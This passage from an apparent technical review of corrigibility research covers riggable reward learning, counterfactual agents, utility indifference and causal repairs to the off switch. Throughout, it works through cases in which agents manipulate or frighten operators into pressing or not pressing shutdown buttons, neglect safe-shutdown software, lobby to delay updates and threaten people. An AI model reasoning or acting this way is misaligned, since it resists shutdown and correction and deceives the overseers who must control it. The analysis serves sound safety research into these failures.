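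Armstrong and colleagues note that their theorem may need impossible environments. In one variant of the parents example, both parents write down their answers, and the child chooses whom to ask and then sees both answers. The original four environments no longer suffice, because the child can now tell which one it is in. The construction adds twelve more, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Their effects on the observations cancel out, so no data the child could collect would show that the model is false.

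Koen Holtman, who has proposed his own causal designs for safe agents, similarly worried in a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* that if the agent clearly can influence the reward function, a prior incompatible with that influence must encode strange assumptions about the environment, which could lead to unsafe or inefficient behaviour. He looked for a toy example to make this clear but didn't find one. The chess game with a coin that responds to the swap seems to be such an example.

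### Learning about the wrong thing

Even with a true model, the reward may depend on the wrong facts. Holtman's main example is a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles over the whole history. Suppose the learning process assigns this function probability 1 after every history. No action can change that, so the process is uninfluenceable. The agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling, because this increases what the function measures without changing the function itself.

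Holtman concluded that this line of mathematics is probably a dead end without further constraints, and suggested representing the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. That verdict is a little harsh, because uninfluenceability was never meant to select the right goal. Counting smiles is a bad goal even for an agent that learns nothing. Armstrong's summary separates how an agent learns from what it learns, and addresses only how it learns. But the word "uninfluenceable" does suggest more protection for the teacher than the definition gives.

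Armstrong's example of sound learning about the wrong thing involves two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. It might ask a random guard immediately and take the answer as correct, or it might investigate until it is sure which guard is honest and then ask that one. The careful procedure is open to manipulation, even though it sounds better. Suppose the AI is nearly sure that the red guard is honest and will say "cake", and death is easier to provide. It can stop investigating just short of certainty, or take control of the red guard and force the answer "death" before it asks. The hasty procedure doesn't allow this manipulation, and the AI learns a real fact about what the guard says, though half the time the guard is lying.

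### Sacrificing reward with certainty

Riggable processes allow worse behaviour, in which the agent chooses an action that lowers its reward under every candidate reward function. In the earlier example, the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function, then asking her is worse than asking the father under both R<sub>B</sub> and R<sub>D</sub>. The child asks her anyway, because her answer makes R<sub>B</sub> the reward function, and it gets 10 − 1 = 9 under R<sub>B</sub> but only 1 under R<sub>D</sub>.

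Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty relative to another if every history it could produce gets less reward than every history the other could produce, under every reward function the agent might end up with. Their Proposition 6 is that the best policy never does this when the learning process is unriggable.

The proof is by contradiction. If some policy π beats the agent's policy in this way, we can choose a threshold g(R) for each reward function R that is below anything π could earn and above anything the agent's policy could earn. The expected reward from π is then higher than the average threshold under π, and the expected reward from the agent's policy is lower than the average threshold under that policy. If the two averages are equal, π has the higher expected reward, so the agent's policy could not have been the best.

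The two averages are equal if every reward function has the same probability under both policies. Unriggability guarantees only that the average reward function is the same. With two distinct candidates, such as R<sub>B</sub> and R<sub>D</sub>, the same average implies the same probabilities, but this doesn't hold when some candidates are weighted sums of others. The proposition fails in the following case, where an agent goes left or right and then a fair coin is flipped.

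| Reward function | Left, heads | Left, tails | Right, heads | Right, tails | Adopted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 21 | −1 | −1 | Left, heads |
| R<sub>2</sub> | 21 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Left, tails |
| R<sub>3</sub> | 11 | 11 | 9 | −11 | Right, heads |
| R<sub>4</sub> | 11 | 11 | −11 | 9 | Right, tails |

The average of R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> equals the average of R<sub>3</sub> and R<sub>4</sub>, so the process is unriggable. All four reward functions give more for left than for right, however the coin lands. Yet the agent earns 1 if it goes left and 9 if it goes right, so it goes right. Conservation of expected ethics, which fixes the probability of each reward function separately, rules this case out and makes the proof work. The choice of which average to hold fixed therefore matters even before considering causation.

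By Theorem 7, a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the process as it is but changes the reward functions it ends with. It must respect averages, so that a mixture of two old functions becomes the same mixture of the two new ones.

A riggable process always has such a relabelling because it has two actions, a and a′, that lead to different expected reward functions. We can therefore relabel so that every reward function gives exactly 1 more after a′ than after a, while the expected function under a gives 1 after a and 2 after a′, and the expected function under a′ gives −1 after a and 0 after a′. The agent gets 1 if it takes a and 0 if it takes a′, so it takes a, although every reward function would have given more for a′. The other half of the theorem, that an unriggable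 process never has such a relabelling, depends on Proposition 6 and needs the same fix.

A riggable process may cause no harm with the reward functions it actually has, but the theorem rules out guaranteeing this from the structure of the process alone.

### The reward that would have been written

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* also describes a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a new agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can find out what the function is but can't change it. If the instruction refers instead to whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write the function itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns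 nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

In formal terms, the designer takes the original process ρ and chooses a default policy, such as doing nothing. The new rule assigns to each environment the reward functions that ρ would have produced there under the default policy π:

P(R | η<sub>π</sub>, μ) = Σ<sub>h<sub>n</sub></sub> P(h<sub>n</sub> | π, μ) × P(R | h<sub>n</sub>, ρ)

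The policy in this formula is fixed, so what the agent actually does makes no difference to it.

A designer can make a learning process unriggable with algebra alone, by adding a correcting term after each action that keeps the expected reward function constant. Suppose one action always leads to the reward function R, and another leads to R or R′ with equal probability. If the first action is the default, the corrected process gives (3/2)R − ½R′ where the second action used to give R, and ½R + ½R′ where it used to give R′. These average to R, as required, but the first penalises success by the standard of R′, which neither original reward function does.

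The four researchers compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one in a small grid. Each agent starts next to its father, with its mother two squares away on the other side. Money one step north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives each career a probability of ½. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its correct career is the one she would name. The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each setup. They took the mother's answer as correct when calculating the ordinary agent's true reward.

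| What the agent believes about its parents | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and gets 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The ordinary agent, like the one choosing between cake and death, updates only on hearing an answer, so it takes five steps to walk to the mother and back. It ends up with 0.4 less than the counterfactual agent, whichever career is correct.

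In the second case, the ordinary agent does not ask, because the answer "doctor" would leave little reward available. It takes the money and credits itself with ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Since the correct career is doctor, its true reward is only the step penalty, −0.1.

The process is unriggable in the third case, and the ordinary agent asks its father because he is closer. It gets 9.7 if he says banker and 0.7 if he says doctor, for an average of 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong career for a true reward of −0.3. Its average true reward is therefore ½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent takes the longer trip to its mother and averages 5.0.

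These runs illustrate the definitions more than they test them. The counterfactual agent does well partly because the researchers scored both agents by the mother's answer, which is the one its default policy leads to. If they had scored by the father's answer, the third case would have favoured the ordinary agent. The first two cases are stronger evidence against the ordinary agent, because its behaviour there makes no sense whichever parent is the authority.

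### What the construction costs

A counterfactual agent needs a default policy that leads to the right lessons, and a precise definition of those lessons. If the agent is to learn by asking a parent, for example, someone has to define "asking" and "parent", a problem that Armstrong and colleagues set aside.

An agent that can't influence its reward function can still influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines an objective that scores outcomes by the preferences a person would have had if the system had done nothing. The system can't change this standard. In one of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it and would come to hate the life if he did. He would keep the ambition if left alone, so an assistant with this objective pushes him into poetry. This changes his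 actual preferences completely, and the assistant keeps him there even though he now dislikes every moment of it.

Carroll and colleagues also try to forbid influence outright by requiring that a person's preferences develop with the same probabilities as they would if the system did nothing. This is an equal distribution condition, so it still permits swaps between equally likely outcomes. It is also very restrictive, since inaction was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. The baseline is hard to specify too, because it isn't clear what "doing nothing" means for a system that people already use every day.

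The most serious drawback of requiring uninfluenceable learning is that it is hard to reconcile with letting people correct the learning process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* concludes that a learning process which people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. People decide whether to modify it partly in response to what the agent does and tells them, so different policies lead to different expected reward functions. Even a small new ability can make rigging possible. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot earns reward for admitting users to the secret part of a forum if they know the password. Its learning is uninfluenceable when it can only check passwords or ask users for them. Once the bot can communicate freely, it can tell a user the password while nominally asking for it.

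A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle the details before switching the agent on, because later corrections may not change what the agent pursues. Suppose the operators of the envelope agent see it do something alarming, realise that they wrote the wrong reward function, and replace the paper. If the agent had stayed off, they would never have noticed the mistake and the envelope would still contain the wrong reward function, so the agent continues to pursue that one.

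## Why does balancing utilities around an off switch leave room for manipulation?

People who see an agent pursuing the wrong goal will usually want to switch it off. But an agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to stop them, because it will achieve less once it is off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They look for a utility function that gives the agent no reason to resist, rather than penalising it for deceiving people or blocking the off switch, since it would then look for ways of doing so that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil.

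Utility indifference compensates the agent for being switched off, so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the off switch. This constrains only the agent's expected utility, so an agent can meet the condition exactly while frightening people into pressing the switch.

### The shutdown problem

The model of Soares and colleagues has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a<sub>1</sub>. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which, perhaps along with other things. Finally the agent takes a second action, a<sub>2</sub>, which may be to shut down. The programmers have written two utility functions. U<sub>N</sub> describes the agent's normal task and may contain mistakes, while U<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single utility function that meets five desiderata:

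1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

In 2015 nobody knew of a utility function that met all five. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes one that meets all but the fourth, and an extension that also meets the fourth. Hudson's agent can refuse corrections without penalty. If it accepts one, it receives the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus a small bonus.

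*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) leaves out the third desideratum because it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. But Soares and colleagues worry that an agent that wants to be shut down and can't reach the button might deliberately do harm until its programmers press it.

### Too little or too much for shutting down

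The simplest combination gives the agent U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, people press the button with probability 1/2, and disconnecting the button reduces the agent's utility by 1. Leaving the button alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × c, and disconnecting it is worth 9, so the agent disconnects it if c is below 8. If c is above 10, the agent would rather be shut down than finish the task, so it makes sure that somebody presses the button.

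These are instances of two theorems. In general, let p be the probability of a press if the agent does nothing special. A manipulation that costs χ and lowers this probability by δ pays whenever

δ × (v − c) > (1 − p) × χ

where v is what the task is worth after the manipulation. Some value of c is always low enough to satisfy this. By a symmetrical argument, some value is always high enough to make the agent pay for a press.

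In the example, neither manipulation benefits the agent if c is between 8 and 10. But this range shrinks when manipulation takes away less utility. If disconnecting the button reduces the agent's utility by only 0.1, the agent does it whenever c is below 9.8. Setting c to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only as long as the task is worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can achieve much more, it will want to prevent its shutdown, and if it suffers a setback, it will want to cause it.

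Thorstad discusses a more general theorem that Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects if the button isn't pressed to its prospects if it is will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it has manipulated the button. Some proposed solutions drop this assumption, but utility indifference keeps it and is meant to make the two prospects equally good for the agent.

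### Compensating the agent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an imagined person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy a powerful AI at the first hint of defection. Normally the AI would have to seize the detonator before defecting. If it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would leave the detonator alone, because a plan with fewer steps is easier to carry out.

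Armstrong's method requires access to the AI's utility function but can be applied without understanding it. A random event determines whether the explosives go off. In worlds where they do, a correction subtracts the average utility of those worlds and adds the average utility of the worlds where they don't. Both averages cover only worlds with the same history up to the random event. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement for this event because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could work out that one result was impossible, the correction would require dividing zero by zero.

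Soares and colleagues adapt this to their three steps. Without a press the agent's utility is U<sub>N</sub>, and after a press it is U<sub>S</sub> + f(a<sub>1</sub>), where

f(a<sub>1</sub>) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a<sub>1</sub>] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a<sub>1</sub>]

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second subtracts the utility it expects under U<sub>S</sub>, so it has no reason to seek a press either. Since f doesn't depend on a<sub>2</sub>, the agent acts on U<sub>S</sub> alone after a press and shuts down.

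Let p now be the probability of a press after a<sub>1</sub>. The agent's expected utility is

E[U; a<sub>1</sub>] = (1 − p) × E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a<sub>1</sub>] + p × (E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a<sub>1</sub>] + f(a<sub>1</sub>))

Substituting for f turns the last bracket into E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a<sub>1</sub>], so that

E[U; a<sub>1</sub>] = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a<sub>1</sub>]

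The expression no longer contains the probability p, so the agent won't give up any utility just to make a press more or less likely. In the earlier example, disconnecting the button is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 10, so the agent leaves it alone.

Compensation like this can work well. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Humans check only 1% of the guests, so the robot expects a reward of about 0.99 per guest if it gives everyone a wristband, and about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. It therefore gives them to everyone. A one-off correction when the robot moves from the door to the bar fixes this by cancelling the reward it expects from serving drinks. The robot then hands out wristbands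 properly and still serves drinks afterwards. But the move happens at a fixed time, so the robot can't make it coincide with bad luck, whereas an agent with a shutdown button can often arrange for the button to be pressed when its luck is bad.

### Managing the news

The agent maximises E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a<sub>1</sub>]. The agent chooses the action after the semicolon, but the formula treats the absence of a press as an observation. Observing a variable gives evidence about its causes, as seeing green grass gives evidence about whether the sprinkler was on. If people press the button only when things go badly, the absence of a press is evidence that things have gone well. An agent that can influence what makes people press can therefore choose what the absence of a press will be evidence of.

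Suppose a project yields 10, or 0 if there is a setback, and the two outcomes are equally likely. By default, people press the button with probability 1/10 whether or not there is a setback, and pressing it ends the project before it yields anything. The agent can arrange in advance, at a loss of 1, for a setback to trigger something so alarming that people press the button if there is a setback and not otherwise. Suppose also that shutting down is worth 2 under U<sub>S</sub>.

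| | Leaves people alone | Arranges to frighten them |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a setback | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of a press | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Probability of a setback, given no press | 1/2 | 0 |
| Expected utility, given no press | 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Compensation f | 5 − 2 = 3 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Expected utility, given a press | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| Agent's overall score | 5 | 9 |
| Average yield of the project, less the cost | 4.5 | 4 |

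The agent frightens people because this raises its score from 5 to 9. Setbacks are as frequent as before, and the project yields slightly less on average. But every setback now leads to a press, and after a press the agent receives what it would have expected without one, which is the value of a project that went well. The two branches are equal in both columns, as the designers required for each action, but this requirement doesn't limit how high an action can raise both.

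If people had been going to press half the time anyway, frightening them would have changed the cases in which they press without changing the probability of a press, just as replacing U by 1 − U reverses every coin toss without changing the odds. The compensation gives the agent a strong interest in when people press, even though it removes the agent's interest in how often they do.

In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 to the agent, and building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10. They compare this with evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of it would be, and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent will also gamble on a better outcome, however unlikely, if it can arrange for the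 button to be pressed whenever it loses.

The same reasoning gives the agent an incentive to prevent some presses. Suppose an arm already presses the button whenever the coin lands heads. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed tails, which has utility 0, so the agent would give up as much as 5 units of utility to remove the arm. This incentive may be the more dangerous one in practice, because U<sub>N</sub> is only a first attempt at describing what the programmers want, and the outcomes with the highest U<sub>N</sub> may be the ones that alarm them most. If the agent realises that the programmers would shut it down after such an outcome, it has an incentive to change them so that they no longer would.

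*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the problem as a conversation with a computer scientist. The scientist suggests scaling the two utility functions so that the AI expects the same utility from each. This works only until the AI's next setback, when it would press the button itself to collect the utility of shutting down. The scientist's next idea is equivalent to making the AI believe nobody can press the button. Such an AI has an incentive to terrify its user into pressing the button whenever it suffers a setback, because if setbacks always lead to presses, and presses are impossible, it concludes that setbacks are impossible too. A footnote says that some clever proposals fail this way, which leaves open whether others avoid it.

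The agent gains from frightening people after a setback only if it arranges the fright beforehand, as it does in the table, or binds its future self to go through with it. Once it has seen the setback, it can no longer treat the absence of a press as evidence that there was no setback. If it recalculates its compensation at that point, frightening people brings it no benefit and lowers its utility by 1. Soares and colleagues therefore describe an agent that can't reach its own button and commits in advance to destructive acts after every disappointment.

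### A lottery ticket and a detonator

A reader had raised much the same objection years earlier in the discussion under Armstrong's blog post about the detonator, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning. Winning is worth 99 and losing is worth −1, so on average the ticket is worth 0, the same as not playing. An agent that is indifferent to its own destruction could buy the ticket and arrange to be destroyed if it loses. It survives only if it wins, so it values the plan at 99.

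Armstrong replied that this fails against the 2010 definition. By the time the quantum measurement decides whether the explosives go off, the agent has already lost the lottery. The correction compares only worlds that share this history, so the agent receives the value of having lost and survived, which is −1. The reader accepted the reply. Soares and colleagues' version is vulnerable because it compares a press with the average over all cases without one, including those in which the agent won. (Some later repairs likewise fix the compensation at the moment of the press.)

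Another participant pointed out a limitation that remains in Armstrong's version. The agent acts as if the measurement will certainly spare it, so it ignores the explosives but not the person holding the detonator, who might have other ways of stopping it, such as calling the power plant. The agent would therefore keep appearing cooperative until it was strong enough to survive every other countermeasure, and ignoring the explosives might make little difference. Armstrong agreed that the difference might be small, but thought the agent might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

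### Keeping the button working

Even an agent that never manages the news has no reason to keep its button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery. Making the machines stop safely when someone presses the button would take slightly more effort.

Suppose the project is worth 10 with safe software and 10.01 without it. If the off switch is pressed, U<sub>S</sub> is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep going. With the safe software, the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10, so the agent expects 10 whether or not there is a press. Without it, the compensation is 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01, so the agent expects 10.01 in either case. The agent therefore omits the safe software to gain 0.01. By Soares and colleagues' Theorem 6, the agent always prefers the action that does better under U<sub>N</sub>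 without a press, no matter how small the gain or how badly that action does under U<sub>S</sub> after a press.

This is harder to repair than managing the news, because the term that makes the agent indifferent also compensates it for the damage. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online alignment reference Arbital, attributes this point to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and concludes that one should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function. The compensation contains −U<sub>S</sub>, so anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the compensation. An agent that can rewrite its own code would not keep its shutdown function, because it expects full compensation for the resulting disaster.

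The corrective reward is also open to manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest leaving a small part of the later reward uncancelled, which would give the agent a slight reason to keep the corrective reward.

Ryan Carey examined a cruder scheme in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), where an agent that shuts down receives the utility it expects once it has reached a state with a working button. The agent may still have an incentive to avoid such states, or to turn into an agent without a button. In Carey's example, the agent allows its shutdown only because avoiding the button would leave it with slightly less utility.

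Soares and colleagues reject requiring the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour however much U<sub>N</sub> it must give up, because the agent could then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. They see a tension between the fourth desideratum and the fifth. An agent that behaves exactly like a U<sub>N</sub>-maximiser before any press will also neglect the button as a U<sub>N</sub>-maximiser would, and the desiderata don't specify how much U<sub>N</sub> it should give up to avoid this.

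Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that an indifferent agent need not ensure that it receives the right instruction. They prove that, under four assumptions, utility indifference makes an agent behave acceptably. The most important assumptions are that people still request shutdown whenever they should, given what they know, and that the agent and its subagents can still shut down when asked. But designers largely wanted indifference to achieve these conditions, so the theorem is more useful as a list of what they must secure by other means.

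A counterexample shows how an agent that is indifferent to shutdown can still manipulate a person. The person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or continue. They ask for what they want unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they sometimes fail to ask for shutdown when they want it. Manipulation also raises the agent's normal reward, so the agent manipulates the person and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The person's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent were shut down. The agent has no interest in the button, so the effect on the person's request is a side effect of pursuing its task.

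Giving the shutdown branch a weight of its own would deal with part of the problem. Arbital considers an agent that scores each action a by

0.75 × E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]

These weights don't depend on the actual probability of a press. The agent now loses utility if its machinery keeps running after a press, so it has a reason to write the safe software. But it can still manipulate what a press is evidence of. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth with probability 99%. If the agent commits to pressing the button exactly when the asteroid hits, it acts as if it had reduced this probability to 25%, because the formula still treats the press as an observation rather than as an intervention, do(press).

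## Do causal counterfactuals repair the off switch?

An agent can manage the news when its formula treats the off switch not being pressed as evidence. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem by replacing the observation with the intervention do(no press), but this works only if the intervention is made in the right place.

### Three repairs

In the setback example, a project is equally likely to yield 10 or 0. Under the original compensation, the agent gives up 1 to frighten people into pressing the button exactly when there is a setback, which raises its score from 5 to 9.

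Nate Soares once proposed a repair that a reader quotes in the discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024). It gives the agent one of two utilities:

U<sub>N</sub> + E[U<sub>S</sub> | do(press)] if nobody presses the button

U<sub>S</sub> + E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(no press)] if somebody does

Shutting down is worth 2, which adds the same amount to both lines, so we can leave it out. An agent that leaves people alone expects 5 with or without a press. If it frightens them, half the cases have no setback and no press, and it gets 10 − 1 = 9. In the other half people press, and it gets E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(no press)], which is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 4. The average is 6.5, so the agent still does better by frightening people. Under the intervention, the agent can no longer infer that the project went well, but the expected value also leaves out the setback that has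 just happened. A press therefore replaces a known result of −1 with an average of 4.

A second repair scores U<sub>N</sub> only under do(no press), whatever people actually do. The agent then expects 5 if it leaves people alone and 4 if it frightens them.

A third repair compensates the agent after a press, but bases the amount on everything known at the moment of the press. If the agent has frightened people, a press comes only after a setback, when the project would have yielded nothing, so the agent gets −1. It gets 9 in the other cases, and the average is again 4.

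| How the agent scores an action | Leaves people alone | Frightens them |
|---|---|---|
| Original compensation | 5 | 9 |
| Soares's formula | 5 | 6.5 |
| U<sub>N</sub> under do(no press) only | 5 | 4 |
| Compensation at the moment of the press | 5 | 4 |

The last two rows agree for a general reason. Let N(u) be the value of U<sub>N</sub> in case u if nobody presses. Without a press, the agent receives N(u). With a press, it receives the best estimate of N(u) at that moment, and over the cases in which people press, these estimates have the same average as N(u). The overall average is therefore E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(no press)]. Frightening people changes which cases end in a press, but its only effect on N(u) is to subtract the utility lost in frightening them. Unlike the original compensation, which balanced the two branches only on average, this one balances them case by case.

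The third repair depends on what the calculation includes. If the people who press the off switch know about the setback but the calculation omits it, the score for frightening them returns to 6.5. An agent that could keep bad news out of the calculation would then have a reason to do so.

A 2025 online discussion gave an everyday version of the third repair. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, the device adds £10 to his reward. The device calculates this amount from his position and the traffic at that moment, so a press can't make up for time he has already lost. Bob has no reason to press the button himself or to keep Alice from pressing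 it. But he won't add even a minute to his walk to take a route that passes close to both places.

### A die that overrides the button

The researcher Jessica Taylor described in 2016 how to get an ordinary expected-utility maximiser to reason about interventions on the button. A hidden three-sided die decides whether a mechanism takes over the button. With a tiny probability ε, the mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does to it. With the same probability, it pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise, the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button goes down but not how the die landed, and it earns utility only when the mechanism takes over. Its expected utility is

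ε × (q × E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U<sub>S</sub> | do(press)])

where q is a constant that the designer chooses. Pushing the button or guarding it is pointless for this agent, because force has no effect on the button in the only cases it cares about. With q = ½, and leaving out the factor ε, it scores ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5 for leaving people alone in the setback example and ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 for frightening them. Once it sees the button go down it pursues U<sub>S</sub>, because among the cases that earn it anything, only the automatic press looks like that. The weight on U<sub>S</sub> also gives it a reason to keep its shutdown machinery working.

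Taylor raised two objections to her own design. The first is that the agent makes bad bets. In the cases it scores, the button's state doesn't depend on what people try to do. Suppose people try to press the button half the time, and somebody offers the agent a bet that wins 2 if the button doesn't do what they intended and loses 1 if it does. The agent considers the two results equally likely and expects to gain 0.5. In reality the button almost always does what people intended, so the agent almost always loses 1. An agent that scores only U<sub>N</sub> under do(no press) is even easier to exploit, because it will pay 1 for a promise of 2 if nobody presses the button, even while someone is reaching for it.

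Her second objection is that the agent has a reason to stop people from resisting. People who push a button and find that it doesn't work will try something else, perhaps bombs. Suppose that in the setback example people try to press the button with probability 1/10 and destroy the project if it fails. Under do(no press), this lowers the project's expected value from 5 to 4.5. If the agent can manipulate people into never resisting, and this reduces the value by only 0.3, it expects 4.7 and so manipulates them. Taylor thought that telling people not to use bombs when the button fails was a brittle and unrealistic solution.

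Both problems arise because the agent plans for worlds that almost never occur. The die roll doesn't affect the button with probability 1 − 2ε, and the agent ignores all those cases, so it acts on strange beliefs about how people's intentions relate to the button. Taylor thought a form of indifference without a causal counterfactual would be better, but was unsure whether one exists.

### Balancing terms in a car factory

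The second objection also applies to compensation at the moment of the press, as simulations in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) show. The simulated agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After the sixth time step, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button that changes the reward for each new one to −2. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare resources to lobby for a later press. If each act of lobbying delays the press by half a step, an uncorrected agent starts lobbying immediately.

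The designer could remove this incentive by raising the reward for electric cars after the button is pressed. In Holtman's simulations, the agent stops lobbying when this reward is exactly 2. With a lower reward it lobbies for a later press, and with a higher one it lobbies for an earlier press. But the designer must find the right number before switching the agent on. Holtman's agent instead calculates a balancing term when the button is pressed. It receives the value it could still have earned under the old reward function, minus the value it can earn under the new one. In the simulations, this term ended the lobbying however much power the agent had.

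In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) extends the design so that people can upload new reward functions through a terminal. He proves that the agent always chooses the action it would choose if its current reward function were permanent. But he says the design "suppresses, but not always fully" the incentive to manipulate people, and gives an example in which the agent still lobbies to delay an update. If the factory goes on building petrol cars for three steps after the update, people conclude the terminal is broken and attack the machinery that makes the cars. The real agent would switch to electric cars, so no attack takes place. But its compensation depends on what it would have earned by ignoring the update, and in that imagined future the attack does take place. Delaying the update also delays the imagined attack, which increases the compensation.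 The agent lobbied in simulations where each act of lobbying delayed the update by 0.4 to 0.8 steps. It did not lobby when it had less power, because it had too little to gain, or when it had more, because it could then hold off the attack within the imagined future.

The agent also plans badly for changes it can see coming. When it can build extra petrol-car machinery in the last step before the update, it stops production to build machinery it will never use. In another simulation, it skips the maintenance its electric-car machinery needs, and the machinery breaks soon after the switch. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps paying out a subsidy until the day the policy changes. He sees some merit in this, because a project team that assumes its goals will never change puts no resources into lobbying its managers. Adding a penalty term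 to the reward function can make the agent do the maintenance.

An indifferent agent may also disable the button for other reasons. It will do so if that raises production by 1%, and leave the button alone if disabling it lowers production by 1%. The designers must therefore make sure that tampering always uses up resources.

Holtman states that the 2020 design meets all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues, including the one on successors. Wentworth disputed this in the discussion of the subagent proposal and suggested a test in which the agent must build a machine that makes one car per step. The machine can either make petrol cars forever or switch to electric cars after a button press. A defender of Holtman's work pointed to simulations in which the agent declines to build successors that resist shutdown. With the balancing term alone, however, a simple calculation supports Wentworth.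 If the machine runs for ten steps and the press comes after six, the agent values the machine that ignores the button at 10 × 2 = 20 and the one that obeys it at 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16.

In a later paper, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman replaced the balancing term with a deliberately false model. The agent plans as if the stop button had no effect, and a separate rule stops it when somebody presses the real button. Applied to the terminal for new reward functions, this method produces the same behaviour as the balancing term, just as the second and third repairs give the same score. It also makes the remaining risks easier to see. The agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, but a paperclip maker might plan to threaten people into helping it, and might block the button first to make its threats more effective. It might also take the terminal apart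 for scrap metal. Holtman recommends placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a nearby supply of metal that is easier to get.

### Ignoring effects through one channel

Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, look for a general way to tell an agent to pursue a goal but disregard whatever its actions achieve by way of a particular variable, such as a button. The agent may choose at random among its actions. Its actual behaviour d determines how likely a press is. It then compares d with every alternative d′, holding the chance of a press fixed at the value that d produces. The behaviour d is optimal if no alternative scores higher in this comparison. In symbols, the score of d′ is

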